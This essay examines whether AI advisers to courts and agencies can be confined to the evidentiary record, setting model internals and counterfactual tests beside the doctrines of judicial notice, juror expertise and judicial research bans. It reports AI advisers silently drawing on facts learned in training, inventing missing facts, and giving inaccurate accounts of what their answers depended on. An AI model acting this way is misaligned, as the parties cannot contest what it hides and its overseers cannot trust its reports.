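# Training AI advisers to reason only from an authorized evidentiary record

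## What a decision record is and where a language model's facts come from

Courts, arbitrators and government agencies often have to decide what happened when two sides disagree. In most such proceedings, the decision-maker may use only the record, which is the evidence and submissions the parties have put forward. Any fact about the case that reaches the decision-maker from elsewhere is extra-record information. Examples include what a judge sees when driving past the scene of the accident and what an arbitrator finds by searching for a party's name online.

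Some agencies are trying out AI advisers, which are language models that read the file and suggest findings. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes pilots at Colorado's labor department, where AI tools help staff with unemployment claims. A language model learns many facts in training, and some of them may concern the case, so it can break the rule against using facts outside the record without looking anything up. Whether such an adviser can be made to keep to the record is an open question, partly legal and partly technical.

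### Why decisions stay inside the record

For formal hearings before US federal agencies, the U.S. Code's *Title 5 § 556* defines the "exclusive record for decision" as the transcript of testimony, the exhibits, and all papers and requests filed in the proceeding. The parties have a right to see this record, to submit rebuttal evidence, and to cross-examine as far as a full disclosure of the facts requires.

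The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1937) shows what goes wrong when an agency relies on facts outside the record. The commission had valued Ohio Bell's property as of June 1925, after hearings that filled thousands of pages. It then estimated the values for 1926 to 1933 from sources it had found itself, which were local tax values, price indices in an engineering magazine, and a federal court's findings in another case. It set the 1926 value at 98.73% of the 1925 figure and the 1933 value at 79.1%, and on that basis ordered refunds of almost $12 million. The company asked to see the documents and answer them, but the commission refused.

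The Court reversed because nobody could check the commission's percentages, though Justice Cardozo's opinion does not hold that they were wrong. If the price lists had been in evidence, the company could have challenged them, or accepted them and challenged the arithmetic. Ohio's supreme court, which reviewed such orders only on the record made before the commission, had approved findings whose evidence was "unknown and unknowable". Cardozo compared the commission to a judge who announces "I looked at the statistics in the Library of Congress" and then reports his conclusion. A language model that answers from its training does much the same, but it cannot produce its sources as the commission could have produced its magazines.

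Even informal hearings must be decided on the evidence presented. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which concerned hearings held before a city cuts off someone's welfare payments, the U.S. Supreme Court did not require a complete record or a long opinion. It still required the official's conclusion to rest "solely on the legal rules and evidence adduced at the hearing", and it wanted the official to give reasons and point to the supporting evidence. It also required an impartial decision-maker. Because a caseworker usually gathers the facts against a welfare recipient, the Court would not rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side as well. A decision-maker who collects facts outside the hearing has a similar conflict, since they become in effect a witness whom neither party can cross-examine.

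*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) extends the point to AI, arguing that if a court relies on a system's output, the parties need to be able to examine how the system produced it, including the prompt and the choice of model. This demand is sensible but not sufficient, because both parties could read the prompt and still not know which fact from the model's training changed the answer.

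### Twelve days of rain

In an invented arbitration decided on documents alone, a contractor claims twelve extra days because rain stopped work in March. The site diary, which the foreman filled in every evening, records rain stoppages on five days. The record consists of the contract, the claim letter, the diary and both sides' written submissions. The arbitrator asks an AI adviser how many days of delay the record supports.

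Here are four things the model may "know" before it opens the file:

- Rain stops concrete pours. This is background about how building works, and nobody could make sense of the diary without it. The adviser may use it. (How much rain stops which kind of pour is another matter, and the parties might well bring experts to argue about it.)
- March has 31 days. Nobody can dispute this, and a court would accept it without proof, which lawyers call judicial notice.
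- The rainfall recorded in that city that month. This is extra-record information, even if the figure is public and accurate, because it goes to the very point in dispute. The weather station may stand at an airport fifteen kilometres from the site. The rain may have fallen at night. A party who saw the figure could say so. *Ohio Bell* drew the line in the same place: the Court accepted without proof that the Depression had lowered prices, but not by how much in a given year.
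- Press reports about the contractor, say that it padded its claims on other jobs. These are extra-record too, and they have nothing to do with the weather. They bear on whether to believe the contractor, who has had no chance to answer them.

A human arbitrator can usually tell these four apart, and can at least remember having read something in a newspaper. A language model draws all four from the same store.

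### Weights and context

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers on an enormous amount of text until the model predicts the next word well. The knowledge the model stores in its weights this way is called parametric knowledge. It is not stored as a list of facts with their sources.

Researchers have a rough account of where a model stores facts. A transformer, the standard design, alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers, and the feed-forward layers work somewhat like a lookup table. A pattern in the incoming text, such as the name of a city and a month, triggers an association stored there during training. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates the storage capacity at roughly two to four bits per parameter. The founding year of an institution takes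 about nine bits, and a month's rainfall to the nearest millimetre would take about the same. Because capacity is limited, a model keeps the facts that recur across the web and loses the rare ones, though bigger models retain more of the rare ones. Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 models of known size, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count.

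A large model may well contain the rainfall figure for a March when a big city flooded, but probably not for a fairly dry March in a small town. When Li asked GPT-4o in May 2024 about a student hacking contest, the model recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. An adviser that lacks a rainfall figure can make one up in the same way, and that information is then false as well as from outside the record.

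The context is the text a user or program supplies with the question. For a record-bound adviser, it should hold the record and some instructions. The model handles this text differently from its stored facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the attention layers as routers. In this account, each position in the text gets a "key" that marks what kind of information is available there, and later positions use the keys to fetch information. The feed-forward layers then enrich what has arrived. To count the rain days, attention has to bring the relevant diary entries forward to the point where the answer begins. Copying from the context relies on a learned mechanism called induction, which *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) contrasts with recall from the feed-forward layers. Roughly, the model detects that the text is repeating an earlier pattern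 and copies what came next the first time.

When the diary contradicts a fact stored in the model, recalling the stored fact competes with copying from the diary, and nothing in the model's basic design gives the record priority. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduces an earlier finding that turning certain attention components up or down changes how often a model gives the remembered answer rather than the one in the text.

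The facts in a record can't be cleanly separated from what the model has learned. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) point out in *Task Matters* that all of a model's behavior, including reading, depends on its learned parameters. An adviser needs its weights to interpret "pour abandoned 10:40" as a rain stoppage, so a rule that banned all parametric knowledge would leave it unable to read. Sun and colleagues sort tasks by the knowledge they require, from copying out a sentence, which needs almost none, to questions the model should answer from its own knowledge alone. Advising on a record falls in between, because the case facts must come from the text but much of the background must come from the weights. Every model they tested did worse on a passage that contradicted what it had learned, even when instructed to rely only on the passage.

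### Four routes for outside facts

Information from outside the record can enter through search as well as through the weights. Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the context before the model answers. It does no harm if the tool searches only the case file, and a file of several thousand pages may need it. Open web search, however, reaches beyond the file. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that AI evaluators should find whatever evidence the supplied text lacks, since an evaluator with a closed and incomplete file falls back on its priors. That is good advice for checking whether software works, but in the rain dispute it would lead the adviser to look up weather station data from outside the record.

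The worry about priors is fair, though. When the file has a gap, an adjudicator can ask the parties for more or find that the record does not settle the question. AI advisers do this poorly. Afane and colleagues gave four AI platforms unemployment claims that lacked a necessary fact, and on average the platforms correctly withheld a decision in only 15% of them.

Struck-out material is the third route. Suppose the contractor files a weather-station printout a week late and the arbitrator excludes it, but it is still on page 212 of the PDF that the adviser reads. As Ding (2026) explains in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, the model computes an internal state for each word as it reads, later words keep drawing on those states, and a later correction does not rewrite them. When Ding tested statements that a later sentence corrected, the old value still influenced predictions in 8 of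 9 models. In most of them, the influence came through the positions after the statement, so the old value had already spread. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found a similar effect in conversations by masking the outdated statement and measuring how the model's preference between the old and new values changed. The old statement still had an effect several turns after the update.

Someone has to take page 212 out before the model reads the file, because telling the model to ignore the page is a weak remedy. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which AI judges drifted toward earlier scores they had been told to disregard. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models had to write a story without revealing a secret word they had been given. The word never appeared in the story, but a guesser could often work it out when the model had 12 billion parameters or more.

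The fourth route is memory of earlier conversations. Many assistants keep notes on past sessions and add them to the context of new ones. If the arbitrator used the same assistant last year on another dispute with this contractor, a note about that dispute may be in the context, where neither party can see it. Such notes affect unrelated work. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) showed that an observer can infer facts about a user's stored memories from a model's routine outputs.

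Search results, excluded pages and stored notes all reach the model as text, which an operator can log, show to the parties or delete. Even if the operator removes all three, the model can still use facts stored in its weights, and there is no corresponding text to inspect.

### A test in two parts

What would it take to call an adviser record-bound? Write its answer as f(R, G, K), where R is the record, G is general knowledge (rain stops pours, March has 31 days) and K is outside knowledge of the facts of this case (the city's rainfall, the press reports). Two conditions have to hold:

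1. The answer changes when the record changes in a way that matters: f(R′, G, K) ≠ f(R, G, K). If the diary had eight rain stoppages in place of five, the adviser should move to eight.
2. The answer stays the same when only the outside knowledge of the case changes: f(R, G, K′) = f(R, G, K). The adviser should say five whether training taught it that the month was wet, that it was dry, or nothing at all.

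General knowledge is free to affect the answer. An adviser who did not know that rain stops pours ought to reach a different result.

An adviser can meet either condition and fail the other. One that awards zero days whatever the file contains is unaffected by outside knowledge, but it is useless because it ignores the file. Another might raise its award when the diary's count changes from five days to eight, but add two days each time because it has learned that March was wet. It responds to the record but still breaks the rule. A single answer proves little, because if the weather station also recorded five wet days, "five" could have come from either source.

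The first condition is easy enough to check on one model. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) describes a test that removes one item from the context, holds everything else fixed and asks the question again four times. If the model originally gave the answer that the item supports, the item counts as influential when that answer comes back at most once, and as not influential when it comes back three or four times. An arbitrator's staff could run this test on the diary. If the model still answers "five" without it, the number has another source, which might be the parties' submissions, a guess or the weights. Asking the model what it used is unreliable. In the same study, eleven frontier models stated what their answers depended on, and they scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a measure where random guessing gets 0.50.

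The second condition is much harder, because K is in the weights. A clean comparison needs two models with the same training, except that one saw the facts of the case and the other did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made this comparison for single documents. Their measure for a document x is

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

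To estimate it, they trained 400 small models for each dataset, each with about 112 million parameters and trained on a random quarter of the documents. *TRAP* (2026) calls models trained without the document the cleanest reference, and notes that a single pair of models gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. Leaving out one document changes little if other documents repeat its content, so in the rain case the model trained without the document would have to miss every page that reports that month's rainfall.

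Training cutoffs offer a cruder way to vary what a model has seen. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of one design, each on text collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. Given a stock-market headline, only a model whose training covered the following days can draw on what happened next. The later models predicted returns better, by 0.264 percentage points for each standard deviation of the signal. In the arbitration, one would give the same file to a model with a cutoff before that March and to another with a cutoff after it. The two models would also differ slightly in general knowledge, because the later one's extra training text would cover more than the rainfall. Each of the twelve models had 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and took about 2,000 GPU hours to train. Yan and colleagues stress that nobody can give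 an earlier cutoff to a model that has already seen the outcome.

Users of commercial models have to improvise. As one of its checks, *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ends earlier, but the two models also differ in general ability, which could explain a gap between them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates how much of an outcome a model has absorbed from how strongly it uses that knowledge when it is supposed to be working from a text. The strength of use is a number between 0 and 1 that cannot be observed directly. For a record-bound adviser, it would have to be zero on the facts of the case, however much the model had absorbed. Most experiments on a single model therefore test for this use indirectly. They leave the weights unchanged, alter the record so that it contradicts or omits what the model has learned,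 and look for answers that the record cannot explain.

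## What the law lets a decision-maker know without proof

The two-part test allows general knowledge to affect the answer but excludes outside knowledge of the case, so it must distinguish between them. In US federal courts, the closest thing to an official distinction is Rule 201 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which governs judicial notice. The rule does not bind arbitrators and covers only a small part of what any judge knows, but it specifies when a court may accept a fact without proof and what the parties are entitled to in return.

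### Rule 201, step by step

The rule applies only to adjudicative facts, the facts of the particular case. Kenneth Davis, the law professor who coined the term in 1942, described them as who did what, where, when, how, and with what motive or intent. To skip proof, such a fact must be beyond reasonable dispute on one of two grounds:

- people in the trial court's territory generally know it, or
- anyone can determine it accurately and readily from sources whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question.

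The first ground depends on local knowledge. Cox (2026), in *Judging What Jurors Know*, recalls the film *My Cousin Vinny*, in which everyone in an Alabama courtroom knows that proper grits take twenty minutes to cook, but the lawyer from New York had to find out. Barger (2013), in *Challenging Judicial Notice of Facts on the Internet*, cites a federal appeals court that also limited this ground to facts in the "unaided memory of the populace". A language model has no home district and stores far more facts than the populace remembers, so the fact that a model contains a piece of information doesn't indicate that the information meets this ground.

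If people would have to look a fact up, whether a judge can accept it without proof depends on the source. Barger gives the example of a woman who claimed royalties for songs she said she had recorded with Elvis Presley in 1999. The judge took judicial notice that Presley died in 1977 and dismissed the case.

A court may take judicial notice of a fact on its own initiative, at any stage, and must do so when a party asks and supplies the necessary information. A party who asks in time has a right to argue about whether notice is proper and exactly what fact the court is noticing, even if the court has already taken notice. The committee that drafted the rule expected such late requests because judges often do not realize they are taking judicial notice.

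In a civil case, the judge must then tell the jury to treat the noticed fact as conclusive. In a criminal case, the jury may accept it or not. The draft that the Supreme Court sent to Congress made noticed facts binding in both, but the House Judiciary Committee thought a binding instruction in a criminal trial was contrary to the spirit of the right to a jury. Barger notes that courts have compared the civil instruction to directing a verdict on that one fact, since the losing side can no longer rebut it or cross-examine anyone about it. The rule sets a high bar for judicial notice because this effect is so severe.

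### Official notice in agencies

Federal agencies can take official notice, a looser counterpart of judicial notice. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require the noticed fact to be indisputable, so an agency can notice more than a court can. But when a decision rests on official notice of a material fact that is not in the evidence, a party who asks in time must get an opportunity to rebut the fact with evidence (5 U.S.C. § 556(e)).

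Justice Cardozo had described notice in much the same way in *Ohio Bell*, nine years before the Act, as sparing one side from producing evidence while leaving the other free to dispute the matter. The commission's price trends did not qualify for notice, because experts could disagree about them and the company had never seen the sources it would have had to dispute.

If an agency's AI adviser relies on something it learned in training without saying so, the agency's staff will not know that they have taken official notice of anything, and nobody will offer the claimant a chance to show the contrary.

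### Facts about the world that shape the law

Rule 201 does not apply to legislative facts. In *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court kept an old rule that one spouse could not testify against the other, reasoning that such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. That reasoning is partly a factual claim, and because the claim is disputable, the Court could not have used it without evidence under Rule 201's standard. Davis argued that judge-made law would stop growing if judges had to ignore every such belief. The drafting committee agreed and adopted the view of another evidence scholar, Edmund Morgan, that a judge determining the content of domestic law may reject what both parties propose and look for data.

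Whether a fact is legislative depends on its use. Suppose a court is deciding whether the law should let contractors claim for rain days that no diary mentions. The care that building firms generally take with their diaries is then a legislative fact, and the court may research it independently. If an arbitrator uses the same generalization to decide whether a particular foreman forgot to record seven wet days in March, it helps to settle an adjudicative fact, and the permission to research it no longer applies.

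A single instruction to an AI adviser will therefore be wrong for part of its work. Limiting it to the file is too strict for questions about what the law should be, but questions about what happened on the site need a tighter limit than "use your general knowledge". It would make sense to ask the adviser the two kinds of question separately.

### Thayer's argument

Judicial notice deals with facts that a court consciously adds, but decision-makers assume most of what they contribute without thinking about it. In an 1898 treatise on evidence, quoted in the notes to the *Rules of Evidence*, James Bradley Thayer wrote that in judicial reasoning "not a step can be taken without assuming something which has not been proved". Davis later gave the example of a witness to an accident who says "car". Everyone in the room understands that the witness means an automobile, not a railroad car, and that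 it moves under its own power and probably has four wheels with rubber tires. Every case uses hundreds or thousands of such facts, and no party could prove them all.

Decision-makers have to accept some generalizations without proof, not only to save time but because no proof could otherwise be complete. For example, the diary entry "pour abandoned 10:40, heavy rain" supports the finding that rain stopped work only if the arbitrator assumes, roughly, that crews who abandon a pour in heavy rain do so because of the rain. The contractor could call a site manager to testify to that generalization. But the arbitrator would then need another one, about how far site managers know their business and tell the truth, and a witness called to support that one would raise the same difficulty.

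Thayer's argument seems right, but it does not justify every use of outside knowledge. It shows that a decision-maker needs unproved generalizations to get from evidence to a finding. If the diary has no entry for March 17, a generalization about rain and concrete cannot supply one.

The drafting committee illustrated the difference with two pairs of cases. In 1932 the Illinois Supreme Court would not take notice that 7956 South Chicago Avenue was in Chicago, so the prosecution had failed to prove where the crime happened. In a later case the same court accepted that 8900 South Anthony Avenue was in Chicago, because the witness was speaking there and people who give a local address usually leave out the city. In that case the judges used outside knowledge to understand what the witness had said.

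In the first case of the other pair, North Carolina's supreme court used a state table of stopping distances to reason that a driver could not have braked in time to avoid a child. A year later it disapproved of a trial judge who had put the same table into evidence by judicial notice. The committee called the earlier use illustrative and thought it needed no formal procedure. But the table helped decide the earlier case too, and the losing side had no better chance to question it. Much of an AI adviser's technical knowledge would enter the same way, as a remark in its reasoning.

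### Jurors with professional expertise

A nurse or an engineer on a jury may know things relevant to the case that are not in evidence. Fraher, writing in the *Indiana Law Journal*, points out that the Federal Rules limit what lawyers and judges may put before a jury but do not address the jurors' own background knowledge. For centuries, courts accepted the use of such knowledge. Liska, in *Experts in the jury room*, recounts that medieval jurors could decide from what they knew of the dispute, and that courts later chose juries for their expertise, including one of cooks and fishmongers to try a man for selling bad food. Modern jurors must keep to the evidence. Liska asks whether a juror who may not open an encyclopedia may use the encyclopedic knowledge she already has, and one could ask the same about a language model.

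Judges usually address jurors' own knowledge with an instruction. *That One Juror* (2017), from the legal blog Simple Justice, reproduces a jury charge that permits jurors to use the knowledge "that an average person would acquire in life" but not to rely on special expertise about a material issue. Appeals courts have had to decide what happens when jurors rely on such expertise anyway.

California is fairly permissive about what jurors may draw on. Under the California Supreme Court's *In re Malone* (1996), jurors may use their professional experience in giving an opinion on a technical subject, if the opinion is based on the trial evidence. A juror commits misconduct by discussing an opinion "explicitly based on specialized information obtained from outside sources". In the same court's *People v. Steele* (2002), a murder defendant blamed trauma from Vietnam and relied on a new kind of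 brain scan, whose control group for his age had 16 people. Jurors with medical experience reportedly told the others that 16 was too few. Jurors with military experience reportedly said that they had attended the same training schools as the defendant and had not learned to kill there. The majority found no clear misconduct because both remarks were possible interpretations of the evidence. Chief Justice George thought the jurors had committed misconduct by bringing in new information that contradicted the evidence, but that this had not harmed the defendant.

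New York is stricter. In the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Maragh* (2000), the prosecution said that a man had beaten his girlfriend to death, and a defence expert testified that she had lost too little blood to die of it. Two jurors were nurses. One told the jury that in her experience such a loss could cause fatal heart failure, and the other made her own estimates of the blood volume and shared them. The court ordered a new trial. As a later decision, *People v Jerge*, sets out the test, a verdict falls when jurors

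1. make a specialized assessment beyond ordinary jurors' knowledge,
2. on a material issue, and
3. pass it to the others "with the force of private, untested truth as though it were evidence".

A California court might well have let some of the nurses' remarks pass, because the prosecution's experts had said much the same.

Oddly, the third condition can excuse a juror's silent use of expertise, which is harder to check than spoken expertise. In *People v. Camacho*, a New York appeals court saw no violation when a juror used nursing training without telling the others and it merely confirmed the medical evidence. *The Problem of the Expert Juror* argues more generally that a juror's flawed expertise escapes the cross-examination an expert witness would face. The California Supreme Court dealt with a juror's mistake in *In re Stankewitz* (1985), where a police officer on the jury had assured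 the others that taking property by force was robbery whether or not the taker meant to keep it.

Courts tolerate jurors' silent use of outside information largely because they refuse to examine how jurors reasoned. California law excludes evidence of that reasoning, and judges defend such rules by saying that inquiries would expose jurors to harassment and discourage frank discussion. These concerns don't protect an AI adviser, which can be run a hundred times on altered files without harassing anyone. Its advice also meets New York's third condition almost by definition, because its job is to pass an assessment to someone else. California's test suits an AI adviser badly too, because the word "explicitly" would excuse one that used specialized outside information without saying so.

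These cases are unlikely to provide a sharp line. In *People v Davis* (2011), which concerned a lawyer on a jury, the judges of the Appellate Division, Second Department, wrote of the "difficulty—perhaps futility" of separating professional expertise from life experience. The federal Constitution does not clearly supply a line either. In *Barnes v. Terhune* (2004), a federal appeals court found no Supreme Court precedent that made it improper for jurors to draw on past personal experience in deliberations.

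### A dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals considered how far common knowledge can replace evidence, and its judges used a chatbot in doing so. Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car for over an hour, with the windows down three to five inches, on an afternoon that reached 98°F. The trial judge took judicial notice of a National Weather Service printout for the outdoor temperature and convicted her of animal cruelty. Nobody had measured the temperature inside the car, and the animal control officer testified that the dog "looked fine". The government argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions.

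The court reversed by two votes to one. Judge Shanker, for the majority, held that factfinders may apply common sense to evidence but may not substitute it for evidence. The risk is greatest when an inference assumes that no mitigating facts existed, and here the car may have stood in shade. Shanker cited a government web page for the claim that air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than air above blacktop, which would bring the car down to 73°F. The majority did not rely on that figure, which it said questioning at trial might have debunked. Its point was that common sense can be wrong in ways that only evidence reveals.

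Judge Deahl, dissenting, replied that factfinders are not "tabula rasa bots whose only inputs are the evidence in the trial record". Deahl also stressed the record, especially the officer's testimony that a longer stay could have been fatal. As a check on common knowledge, Deahl asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car under these conditions was harmful and got an unqualified yes. Three law clerks who asked the same question also got a yes. Deahl then described an older case, in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at about 25°F, and ChatGPT's answer was in effect that it depended.

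Shanker tried the same method on another precedent. In *Long v. United States* (2017), the court held that a jury could not find beyond a reasonable doubt that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000 without evidence of its mileage, maintenance or price. ChatGPT valued the car at $3,000 to $5,000. Deahl then added the words "beyond a reasonable doubt" to the question, and ChatGPT said the answer depended on mileage and condition. This exchange discredits the method more than either judge's argument does, because each judge got an answer that helped his case by choosing the wording.

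Neither judge thought ChatGPT a good proxy for common knowledge. Deahl noted that it can name the forty-first element, niobium, which few people can. The dissent claimed only that a belief is slightly more likely to be common knowledge if it is true, and much less likely if it is false. That is fair, but it means using ChatGPT as a reference work, and people can reasonably question the accuracy of a program that sometimes invents facts. Li found that models of every size tend to keep the facts that recur across the web, which might provide a better indicator. If even very small models can state a fact, people have at least written about it often, though the people of Washington may still not know it.

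Judge Howard, who joined the majority, wrote separately about courts' use of AI and was mostly concerned with confidentiality, security and bias. Howard approved of both colleagues' experiments because neither judge had delegated the decision.

### The rain dispute under these rules

If the arbitrator chose to follow the court doctrines, the facts an adviser might use in the twelve-day claim would sort roughly as follows.

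| Possible fact | Legal status | What the parties should get |
|---|---|---|
| March has 31 days | Beyond dispute, so open to judicial notice | A hearing if they ask |
| Rain stops concrete pours | Background needed to read the diary | Nothing formal |
| A given amount of rain rules out a given kind of pour | Specialist knowledge, open to dispute | Expert evidence, or at least disclosure and a chance to reply |
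| The city weather station's figures for March | Open to notice from official data | The figures, their source and a chance to answer |
| Rain stopped work on seven days the diary omits | Disputed adjudicative fact | Proof |
| The contractor padded other claims | Disputed, and known only from the press | Proof, if it is relevant at all |
| Whether the law should require diaries for rain claims | Turns on legislative facts | Legal argument |

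The weather station's figures start outside the record but can be added to it. The trial judge in *Ross* accepted a printout of such figures, and an arbitrator could do the same after showing it to both sides. In the notation of the two-part test, formal notice moves a fact from K, the outside knowledge of the case, into R, the record. An adviser that silently recalls the same figures skips this step, so the figures are not usable.

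Even after notice, the figures show only how much rain fell at the station. The printout in *Ross* established how hot it was outdoors, but not how hot the car was. An adviser that raised five days to twelve because the month was wet would be assuming that the site had no shelter, no indoor work and no dry mornings. The comparison is limited because *Ross* was a criminal case. An arbitrator who only has to decide what is more likely than not could draw a stronger inference from the same figures, if they were in the record.

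G, the general knowledge that may freely affect the answer, includes what ordinary people need to understand and weigh evidence. It does not automatically include everything known by an engineer who specializes in concrete, even though that knowledge is also general.

"Only from the record" can mean that every finding about the parties and events rests on something in the record, including facts the arbitrator has formally noticed, but it cannot coherently mean that the adviser knows nothing else. The adviser may use unproved general knowledge to connect that evidence to a finding, but not to replace missing evidence. Where the connection takes specialist knowledge and the parties disagree, the adviser should state it openly so that they can contest it. The line between connecting evidence and replacing it will remain unclear in some cases. Three judges read the same trial record in *Ross*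 and could not agree on whether common sense was being used to interpret the evidence or to replace it, so no training target for a model can define that line more precisely in the hard cases.

### Has the internet made everything noticeable?

One could argue that almost every fact now qualifies for judicial notice, and that keeping to the record has become a formality, because a judge can check almost any fact on a phone. *Trial by Google* (Bellin and Ferguson, 2014) describes a case that makes this argument appealing. A man faces a heavier sentence if he had cocaine within 1,000 feet of a school. A quick search shows that he stood 50 feet away, and the defence concedes that the map is accurate. Making the prosecutor call a surveyor would be silly. The paper also mentions official flood records, which resemble the rainfall figures. Bellin and Ferguson expect courts to take judicial notice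 of more and more facts, and they warn that people in the courtroom will look up answerable questions anyway, outside the court's control.

The objection is largely right about distances, dates and official measurements, but it goes too far with most other facts. A fact does not become generally known because it is easy to find, as Barger points out, and many websites are unreliable. Bellin and Ferguson would have courts ask whether a source knows the subject, is free of relevant bias and has a motive to be accurate. A national weather service should pass that test, but a news story based on a rival's complaints about the contractor probably would not. The parties here are arguing about whether this crew stopped work on March 17, and nobody has published that information. Notter (2025), in *Why Trial Lawyers Should Take Greater Notice of Rule 201*, still describes the rule as underused.

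Another problem with the objection is that judicial notice has procedural requirements. The court must identify the fact, and the parties can ask to be heard on it. If people would have to look the fact up, there must also be a source they can examine. Easier searching helps get facts into the record this way, but it doesn't justify using facts that were never added.

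## Bans on independent research by judges, jurors and their advisers

Judicial notice governs the facts a judge openly accepts without proof. Other rules stop judges from finding facts for themselves, and the best known is Rule 2.9(C) of the Model Code of Judicial Conduct. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organization, drafts this code, and states can adopt it as binding ethics rules. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's version, *§ 5-302.9. Ex parte communications*, a judge "shall not investigate facts in a matter independently" and must decide only on the parties' evidence and any facts that qualify for judicial notice. The rule therefore restricts both what a judge may do and what a decision may rest on. A judge who looks up a disputed fact and relies on it breaks both parts, but an AI adviser can bring an outside fact into a decision without anyone having investigated.

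The rule is one of several on ex parte communications, which are contacts with the judge that leave out a party. It belongs there because a judge who reads a website about the case has in effect heard from a witness the parties don't know about.

The ban has a broad exception and does not apply everywhere. Thornburg, in *The Curious Appellate Judge*, points out that the exception for judicial notice is a loophole that lets judges look up indisputable facts, and research legislative facts as much as they like without telling anyone. Liou and Tran (2019), in *Internet (Re)Search by Judges, Jurors, and Lawyers*, count 36 states that had adopted the model code, but the code of conduct for federal judges has no matching provision. Pileggi (2018), in *ABA Issues Opinion on Judges’ Use of Internet for Factual Research*, reports that many states, including Delaware, have not adopted this rule. Judges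 in those states have to rely on the law of judicial notice instead.

### Opinion 478 and the internet

In December 2017, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 478, which explains how the rule applies to online searches. The opinion is only advisory, though several courts have cited it with approval. According to the American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018), one reason the opinion gives for the ban is that information on the web may be biased, misleading or false. Another reason, as the ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* summarizes it, is that a judge in an adversarial system should not also act as advocate and witness.

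The committee's main test is whether the information is "of factual consequence in determining the case" (quoted in McGuireWoods' *ABA-478*). If it is, the parties must have a chance to test it. The judge's purpose also matters. A judge may not go online to corroborate or discredit an adjudicative fact, or to fill a gap in the record.

One of the committee's examples is a restaurant worker's suit for overtime pay. A lawyer argues that the plaintiff cannot have worked more than 40 hours a week because the restaurant keeps limited hours. The judge doubts this, checks online, and finds that the restaurant opens 15 hours a day, seven days a week. The suspicion may well be right, but the search still violates the rule. The judge should instead ask the parties for evidence of the opening hours.

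Whether a judge may do background reading depends on timing. A judge in a district with many contamination cases may read about the subject before any such case arrives, just as judges attend seminars. Once a case is pending, even general reading is not allowed if the judge will use it to decide a material fact. For example, if experts disagree about what caused a fire, the judge may not read about fire investigation techniques to choose between them. The distinction is a little artificial, because the judge still remembers earlier reading when a case arrives, but reading done before a case exists cannot be aimed at helping one side.

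A federal court took roughly this approach in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. McDonnell* (2018). It cited the opinion and disclosed that it had done extensive background research for jurisdictional and other preliminary issues, "but not on the specific frauds charged".

For research on people, the limits depend on who they are:

- **Parties and jurors.** The judge may not look at their social media or websites.
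- **Lawyers.** The judge may look up an unfamiliar lawyer, much as judges once used a printed directory, but not to decide how far to believe that lawyer's evidence.
- **A party's earlier cases.** The judge may search the court's own files, because courts can take judicial notice of them. McKoski, in *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases*, lists the conditions: the judge has to make sure that the records concern the same person, leave sealed records alone, and tell the parties in advance.

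In the rain arbitration, the press reports about the contractor's other claims would fail this test. The ABA's code does not bind arbitrators, but an arbitrator who adopted it could not search for those reports or ask an assistant to do so.

### Jurors who look things up

Jurors may not research the case either, and the consequences can be more drastic because a jury gives no reasons for an appeals court to check. Liou and Tran list two remedies for the injured party, a mistrial and a motion for a new trial.

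Many courts that ban outside research still let jurors use what they already know. A nurse on a California jury may use her training to interpret the medical evidence, but she may not look up the condition during a lunch break. A ban on research is easier to enforce than a ban on prior knowledge would be, because a search leaves a browser history and another juror may see it, while nobody can observe the nurse remembering a lecture.

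### Zantac and the prison timetable

The best-known dispute about judicial research arose from a prisoner's lawsuit over heartburn pills. Jeffrey Rowe, an Indiana prisoner with acid reflux, had kept Zantac in his cell and taken it when he needed it. In January 2011 staff took the pills away and began giving him one at 9:30 a.m. and another at 9:30 p.m. The prison served meals at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m., so he got each pill six and a half hours before the next meal. Rowe swore that he was in pain for five and a half hours after eating. He sued the staff for deliberate indifference to a serious medical need, which is much harder to prove than malpractice.

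The only expert evidence came from William Wolfe, a prison doctor and one of the defendants, who swore that the time of day did not matter because each pill worked for twelve hours. Rowe had no lawyer, and the trial judge had refused his requests for one and for a medical expert. The judge then granted the defendants summary judgment, which ends a case without trial when no material fact is genuinely in dispute.

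In *Rowe v. Gibson*, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit reversed by two votes to one on the claim about timing. Judge Posner (2015) consulted the websites of the manufacturer, the Mayo Clinic and a standard drug reference. The manufacturer advised taking Zantac 30 to 60 minutes before eating to prevent symptoms. Posner did not take judicial notice of this advice or treat it as proven, and the defendants remained free to rebut it. He placed it between facts that need adversarial proof and facts open to judicial notice, and used it to emphasize that there was a factual dispute.

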